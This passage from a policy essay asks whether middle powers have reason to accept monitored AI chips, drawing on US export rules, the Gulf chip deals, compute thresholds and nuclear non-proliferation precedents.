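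time to reach 10²² operations = 10²² ÷ (16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 625,000 seconds

or about a week. Reaching 10²⁴ would take about two years. An unmonitored group could therefore do a little of the restricted training, but it could not practically reach the banned level.

These limits would become less effective over time without further controls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, a developer would need only one twenty-seventh as much after three years. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall in this way. The draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms, a restriction that they admit is controversial and would normally be a bad idea.

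Each member would have 120 days to move its larger groups of chips into declared facilities and register them, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. The rules on sales depend on the buyer:

| Sale | Rule |
|---|---|
| AI chips to a member | Normally approved, but tracked, with 14 days' notice of each transfer |
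| Chipmaking equipment to a member | Allowed only if every member of the Executive Council agrees |
| AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a non-member | Normally refused |

Members would have a clear advantage over outsiders from the start, unlike the early members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and China would also have to obey the training limits, so the draft has no equivalent of the nuclear-weapon states. But they would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, and each would have a veto. A middle power that wanted its own chip industry would need permission from both, which would put chipmaking equipment in much the same position as enrichment technology.

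Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such an agreement, but there is some support inside the industry. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter on 28 July 2026 asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The letter is quoted in tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*.

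### The three-tier rule of January 2025

What importing countries have actually been offered is more limited. In its last week, the Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups:

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First tier | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Second tier | Most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the Gulf states | A national limit of about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, with several ways to get more |
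| Third tier | China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo | Effectively none |

A government in the second tier could double its chip limit by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security. A company could get many more chips by becoming a "validated end user", which required it to meet American standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff, and to report regularly to the US government. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the limit.

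The rule required reports and security checks at the data centre, but did not require built-in tracking in the chips. Most complaints were about how it ranked countries. It put ten members of the European Union in the first tier and 17 in the second, although they share a single market. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected on the day of the announcement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO member that spends heavily on defence, complained that it had been put in a lower tier than its allies.

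On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. South Koreans had complained of similar treatment when the United States refused to let them reprocess nuclear fuel. The rule lasted four months, so nobody learned whether second-tier governments would have accepted its security terms in return for more chips.

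### The Gulf deals

President Trump visited the Gulf in the same week and began to negotiate with countries individually. The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced an AI data-centre site in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of planned power capacity. Press reports described a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an Emirati company, and the rest to American companies operating there. Saudi Arabia's new state-backed AI company, Humain, also announced large purchases.

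In return, the UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones, prevent the diversion of chips and invest in data centres in the United States. G42 had already begun making concessions. It moved away from Chinese equipment, and Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 came with security assurances that the two companies had worked out with both governments.

The chips arrived more slowly than the announcements suggested, because the US government still had to license each export. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It required both companies to meet strict security and reporting conditions but did not publish these in full, so outsiders cannot tell how much the UAE and Saudi Arabia have agreed to reveal, or compare their terms.

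The UAE accepted American conditions early and got access to American technology, as it had with reactors. But the chip deals give it less certainty than its nuclear agreement did. They depend on licences, which a later administration can refuse, and each new generation of chips needs new approvals.

### Location checks in Congress and China's accusation

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require companies to verify the location of exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three possible methods in the draft: inspections of facilities, statements from companies, and signals from the chips.

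China responded to the idea before Congress had voted on it. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that tracking and remote shutdown were already possible. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability.

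Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a longer published reply that chips should have neither backdoors nor "kill switches" that let someone turn them off remotely. He said such features would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. He was willing to accept software that customers choose to install and can control.

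The American debate often distinguished location checks from remote shutdown, but the Chinese accusation did not. A chip can respond to a timed query without giving anyone the power to disable it. But buyers have to trust the seller on this, since few could inspect billions of transistors. This is why Aarne and Petrie put so much effort into joint designs and independent tests.

In December 2025 it emerged that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was operating in. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, nevertheless opposed the Chip Security Act, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsored the bill, recalled in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". The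 company put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account. But Ansari also rates software location checks as near-term, so cost and customers' reactions are probably bigger obstacles than feasibility.

In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Chip Security Act is probably another of the three. It was one of the bills under consideration in November, and Senator Jim Banks said the package includes legislation by Tom Cotton, the act's Senate sponsor (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). Congress had not yet passed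 the defence bill when Banks spoke.

### New licences for five countries, and their replies

On 19 November 2026 the United States issued a rule without waiting for Congress. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. The rule also restored earlier licence requirements for groups of countries that include China and the Gulf states.

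A second part covers remote use. A Chinese company does not need to smuggle chips if it can rent them in Malaysia over the internet. Data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says this aligns controls on remote access with those on physical shipments. To comply, a data centre must know who its customers are and who owns them, so the rule effectively requires some monitoring of use, even without any reporting by the chips themselves.

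American companies are largely exempt from the five-country requirement. They can import chips to their data centres in these countries without a licence if the exporter reports the transaction, while a Malaysian or Japanese company in the same country needs a licence. In 1967, West German manufacturers feared much the same disadvantage from nuclear inspections, but the chip rule has no equivalent of President Johnson's voluntary offer.

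Singapore responded cautiously, studying the rule and talking to American officials about its scope (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*). A spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub, underpinned by a strong rule of law", and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). This suggests that Singapore would rather earn easier treatment than challenge the controls, but the phrase "trusted access" doesn't specify what it would accept in return.

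Malaysia has more at stake in data centres, having attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in them since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). It had already shown it was willing to police some of the trade itself by requiring permits for re-exporting American AI chips from July 2025. On 18 November its government said data centres must comply with the new American rule.

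The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that two weeks later Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected restrictions on investors from other countries. This position will be hard to maintain, because the rule's licence requirement falls mainly on the companies Anwar wants to protect, and Washington can enforce it without Malaysia's consent by refusing to let the chips leave.

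Anwar has since told two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the effects, and raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong. Tens of thousands of Malaysian jobs could be affected, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026). Both governments were responding to licence requirements that Washington had imposed on them. The United States had not offered guaranteed supply in exchange for monitored chips.

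## Would a middle power have good reason to accept monitored AI chips?

Suppose the United States did guarantee a country's supply of advanced chips, on condition that someone could check where the chips were and perhaps what they were running. Suppose also that the country was a middle power, meaning a state with real industrial or diplomatic weight that neither leads in frontier AI nor has nuclear weapons under the NPT. It would have good reason to accept if

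pV + S − I − F ≥ O

Governments that considered nuclear safeguards had to weigh the same six things:

| Term | Meaning | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of access | The UAE orders four reactors, 2009 |
| p | Chance that the supplier keeps its word | The US Senate lets fuel go to Tarapur by two votes, 1980 |
| S | Assurance gained from others' acceptance | Brazil and Argentina agree to inspect each other's plants, 1991 |
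| I | Cost of intrusion | West German companies fear for their trade secrets, 1967 |
| F | Options given up | The UAE renounces enrichment, 2009 |
| O | Outside option, or what the state can get if it refuses | Egypt gets Russian reactors without the Additional Protocol, 2015 |

Rearranging the condition gives the lowest acceptable chance that the supplier keeps its word:

p ≥ (O + I + F − S) ÷ V

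To illustrate with invented numbers, let V = 100, S = 5, I = 10, F = 20 and O = 45. Then p must be at least 70 ÷ 100, or 0.70. Adding 10 to the intrusion, the options given up or the outside option raises the minimum p by 0.10. If the value of access were below 70, even a fully reliable promise would not be enough.

The formula assumes that a state gets nothing if the supplier breaks its word. This is often too pessimistic, since India found French fuel for Tarapur in 1982. If the state could salvage something worth R, that would add (1 − p)R to the left-hand side. With R = 30, the lowest acceptable p falls from 0.70 to about 0.57. Chips that keep working after a cut-off have some salvage value, while chips that need a new licence every few months have almost none. A buyer therefore has more reason to worry about remote shutdown than about location checks.

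### Chinese chips and Chinese models

A government that turned down monitored American chips would find few Chinese ones to buy. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile updated in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Under its preliminary understanding with Washington in 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, the Huawei site would have less than a sixth of the computing power of a full year's allowed imports.

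Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computation out of each gigabyte, so Huawei's output of computing power would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

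Foreign buyers would also have to compete with Chinese companies for these chips. Malaysia announced a plan in May 2025 to deploy 3,000 of them, but Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* said that Chinese production would probably fall short of domestic demand. The chips' software is also bug-prone and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which predicts that even Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for the next few years.

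American policy towards China could change this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. China could then build data centres abroad, and might make a government in Southeast Asia a good offer based on American chips.

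Chinese open-weight models are easier to get than Chinese chips, because anyone can download them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes growing use of models that need less computation, and reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and to train some. A country with older or weaker chips can therefore do more than it could a few years ago, so it has less need to accept monitored ones. But the same models make Nvidia chips more useful, because a country can run the models on them without depending on an American AI company. A government could probably run an assistant for its civil service without monitored chips, but it probably couldn't train its own frontier model without them.

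The United States can also make refusal less attractive. Its November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, which worsens their alternatives to accepting monitoring without promising them anything. A government may accept conditions because its alternatives are worse and still resent them, as Japan did after the 1977 compromise over its Tokai plant.

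### Chips without the best models

The value of a country's chips depends on what it can run on them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies doubted their strongest models could be released safely. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic has since published charts that include three unreleased models from August, September and November. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

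Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said it will stop releasing models, and an unreleased model may just be waiting for tests. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back". But an importing government should allow for the possibility that releases will stop. States that joined the NPT around 1970 had little reason to expect limits on sales of reprocessing technology, yet before the end of the decade the main exporters had agreed to show restraint in selling it.

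A country that bought chips mainly to run American models would lose the most if it were cut off from those models. A country with its own AI developers might value its chips more if it could no longer rent the best models from abroad. Some governments may therefore value chips alone much less than chips with guaranteed access to models.

### How long the supplier must keep its word

A modern reactor can run for about sixty years, but AI chips fall behind within a few years, so a country has to keep buying new ones. Suppose it needs five rounds of purchases, and each goes ahead with probability q as long as the earlier ones did. On average it receives this share of the promised chips:

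(q + q² + q³ + q⁴ + q⁵) ÷ 5

If q is 0.90, the share is about 0.74, just above the 0.70 in the example. If q is 0.85, the share is about 0.63, and the country should refuse, so a supplier that looks fairly reliable at each sale can still be too unreliable over fifteen or twenty years.

The American record since 2025 does not support a high figure. The Trump administration dropped the three-tier export rule two days before companies had to comply. It then made deals with the Gulf states that either side could undo. Just Security noted that the United States could limit or withdraw export licences, while the Gulf states could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips. It also doubted whether such hurried deals would survive a change of party in Washington. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

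Frequent replacement has one advantage for the buyer. A state that gives up enrichment may need decades to build the industry later, but a state with monitored chips can reconsider at each new generation. If it refused to buy the next one, the supplier would lose sales, so the supplier has some commercial reason to keep its promises, at least while it has competitors.

### Secrets, lost customers and assurance

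An inspector who weighs uranium learns how much the plant handles and something about its layout, but records of an AI training run could reveal methods for a competitor to copy. The same data centre might also process medical or military data.

An American case shows how sensitive AI developers are about this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which gave METR unusually broad access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company still redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers. A French or Korean company would probably be more guarded with an American agency, since its main competitors are American.

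How much a state loses by accepting monitoring therefore depends partly on who the monitor is. States accepted nuclear inspectors from the IAEA, whose board included importing countries. For chips, the monitor might be Nvidia or the US government. Aarne and Petrie propose joint or duplicated designs to prevent hidden backdoors. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025), Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse warn that owners may reject chips that "call home" with details of their work, and prefer a device that checks locally whether the chip complies with the rules and reveals only the result. Cryptographic proofs could reveal even less, but they still take too much computation for most AI uses.

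A location check is much less intrusive than any of this. How much the state gives up depends mostly on the conditions that come with the check. G42, the Emirati AI company, moved away from Chinese equipment. Data centres in Malaysia now need a licence if they rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, and losing those customers could matter more to Malaysia than the checks.

Monitored chips now offer the least in assurance, S. If Brazil accepts nuclear inspection, Argentina has one less threat to worry about. Thailand gains no comparable safety from knowing that Malaysia's chips are still in Malaysia, because the main purpose of these checks is to keep chips from China. S would be larger if monitoring enforced limits on dangerous AI development everywhere, including in the United States and China.

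Information about rivals can also make a technology race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that must choose between making a technology safe and getting ahead. They take more risks when they learn that they are level, and fewer when they learn that they are far apart. This applies mainly to the leading powers, but a middle power would share the consequences of an accident.

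Some leading AI companies are offering to accept outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to publish how the company divides its computing power and to host evaluators from several organisations. This resembles President Johnson's 1967 offer to accept nuclear inspection. Such openness would make unequal treatment easier for middle powers to tolerate, but a company can withdraw a voluntary offer.

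### Whether chips are still the right thing to watch

Uranium enriched for a bomb differs physically from reactor fuel, but computation leaves no physical trace, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out. An inspector therefore can't tell from a used chip whether it ran a weather forecast or a banned training run. Inspectors also lack a good way to decide how often to visit, because nobody can predict new AI abilities nearly as well as the IAEA can estimate how long a state would need to make material for one bomb.

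Nuclear exporters can sell a reactor and withhold centrifuges, but chip exporters have no comparable way to separate harmless uses from dangerous ones. The same chips serve both, and many weaker chips can do much of what a few strong ones can.

The amount of computation is also becoming a less reliable sign of a powerful model. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Using the previous section's assumption that an H100 manages about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second,

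chips needed to reach 10²⁶ operations in 100 days = 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 11,600

In November 2025 the United States authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy three times as many chips, and much faster ones. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic now recommends that regulation start at 10²⁵ operations, which about 1,200 H100s could reach in the same time. The three-tier rule of 2025 did not count orders of that size towards a country's limit.

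backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring computation. Such proposals assume that only large, monitored sites could use the latest algorithms, and smaller sites may soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the strongest may still have taken more.

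Chips may still matter a great deal for the research that precedes a training run. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

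software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

If labour stays the same, four times as much computation makes AI progress about 1.9 times as fast. METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli puts the share at under half after accounting for the additional computation, and concludes that the evidence favours rules on the computing used for research. But a country that copied published methods could skip many of the experiments behind them.

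AI companies are considering other measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text during its initial training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal but objects that pretraining loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Companies could stay within such a limit by shifting effort to that stage.

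Chips therefore remain worth monitoring, but as algorithms improve, the rules would have to cover smaller groups of chips or give evaluators access to the models themselves. Either change would make monitoring more intrusive after a country had agreed to it. Governments can expect requests for further concessions, like those NPT members faced when exporters added conditions after 1974.

### Technology in exchange for restraint

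A leading state might do better to share technology than to ration it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a competition between a leader and a laggard in which new technologies bring private benefits but expose everyone to risk. In the model, the two can sometimes make a pact, without an outside enforcer, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact lasts as long as each side expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it.

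If being ahead is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only when the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. A laggard close behind has a good chance of winning and is reluctant to stop. A leader far in front has little reason to offer anything for restraint, because the laggard is no threat. Most middle powers are too far behind to get much from such a pact. Malaysia would lose little by promising not to train a frontier model, but the United States would offer little in return, because Malaysia is unlikely to train one anyway. A state with strong AI developers could ask for more.

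Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest giving states subsidised access to advanced models if they do not develop their own. This would suit importers that mainly want to use AI. It would be less attractive if companies kept their best models to themselves.

The exchange also needs a technology that the leader can share safely. *Stafford and Trager* draw inspiration from nuclear non-proliferation, but *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that critics think the nuclear bargain did more harm than good. Matthew Fuhrmann's finding that civil nuclear assistance made countries more likely to seek weapons partly supports these critics. The objection is stronger for chips, because a laggard could use them to do what it had promised not to do. Sharing medical models or the results of safety research would avoid much of this problem.

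*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that helping a laggard catch up can make everyone safer or less safe, depending on how capable and hostile the laggard is. A weak or only moderately hostile laggard avoids a risky technology until it has caught up, so helping it raises the risk. A capable and very hostile laggard may cut corners because it is behind, so helping it can lower the risk. Most middle powers are closer to the first kind, which gives the leader a reason to share finished services rather than the means to build them.

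### What nuclear verification suggests

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic that such promises can be checked. Baker examined verification under nuclear non-proliferation treaties, American-Russian arms limits and test bans. In each category, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure, but weaker earlier systems did, notably in Iraq.

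Baker then considered whether checks built into AI chips would face harder problems:

- Secrecy: nearly all states disclosed where their civil nuclear plants were, and the superpowers even disclosed missile bases. Methods that protect data could reduce the remaining risk for chip owners.
- Cost: a rough calculation puts direct inspection costs at or below what states accepted for nuclear non-proliferation, provided the rules cover only large-scale AI development.
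- Lack of precedent: all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, so governments could begin with a limited system and expand it.

Baker concludes that the problems would be manageable if governments first developed secure, affordable methods and set up an initial system that they could strengthen quickly. Most of those methods are still unfinished. Baker also cautioned in 2023 that states might accept less expense and inconvenience for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was then a low priority. Governments have since become more worried.

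The nuclear record is also less reassuring than it seems, because the strongest safeguards systems faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating and researchers cannot count secret programmes that nobody has found.

Starting small and expanding later is risky for a middle power. A light first agreement keeps intrusion low, but flexible powers let others demand more once the country depends on the chips. The Additional Protocol of 1997 avoided this by leaving each state free to refuse it. A government could accept a limited system with more confidence if every expansion needed its consent, but the system would then be strengthened more slowly than Baker recommends.

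### What middle powers signed in 2026

Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September 2026. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene governments when AI crossed certain thresholds. They also wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access" to AI's benefits. The signers included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the UAE. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), published the next day, gives the number of countries as 21 rather than 20.

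France hosted a second declaration, the Paris Call, on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first signatories. By the next day the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The French group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power.

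The Paris Call covers evaluations, incident reports and independent oversight of AI developers, but does not mention monitoring chips. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include "verification" among the areas where results are urgent, while the Canadian version leaves it out. This may be only a drafting difference, but it suggests the governments had not agreed on any particular system.

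Signing either declaration placed very little burden on an importing country, because the main demands in both were on the companies that build frontier models. Of the five countries that need licences under the American rule of November 2026, only Singapore was among the September signers. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand were on neither list. They may not have refused to sign, since both declarations stayed open for signature. But the governments with the most direct experience of chip controls have mostly not endorsed international verification of AI.

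### Three kinds of state

The illustrative figures below set the value of access at 100 for each state, so they do not compare one state's gains with another's.

| State | S | I | F | O | Lowest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importer allied to the United States | 10 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 0.35 |
| Non-aligned state with several suppliers | 0 | 10 | 25 | 45 | 0.80 |
| State that makes part of the chip supply chain | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 0.60 |

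An allied importer such as Norway or Poland has the best reason to accept. It is unlikely to build its AI industry on Huawei chips, so it would give up little, and it already relies on the United States for its defence. Location checks would probably be worth accepting even without a perfect guarantee of supply. The main danger is unequal treatment, such as Poland's place in the second tier in 2025. Allies also worry about dependence. Nordic and Baltic ministers adopted a statement in November 2026 about relying too heavily on a few digital suppliers, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

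A non-aligned state such as Malaysia has less reason to accept monitored chips. It would lose Chinese customers and gain hardly any assurance, and the United States has not promised to supply it with chips. Chinese chips are too scarce to replace American ones, but open-weight models and foreign investment make a partial refusal realistic. Malaysia's best choice is probably to accept checks at data centres that use American chips and keep its other data centres outside the agreement, as states could do with nuclear facilities under item-specific safeguards in the 1960s. Washington might reject this, because chips and customers can move between sites.

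The Netherlands and Japan supply equipment that chipmakers need. They have more secrets to protect than an ordinary importer and might have to accept limits on their own exports, so they need a fairly reliable promise from the United States. But they can also make that promise more reliable, because the United States would risk losing their cooperation if it broke it. Neither has much reason to accept a system that the United States designs and runs alone. They could ask for a vote on its rules and for the same checks on American data centres. They would have the most influence before the system is in place, as West Germany and Japan did before they ratified the NPT.
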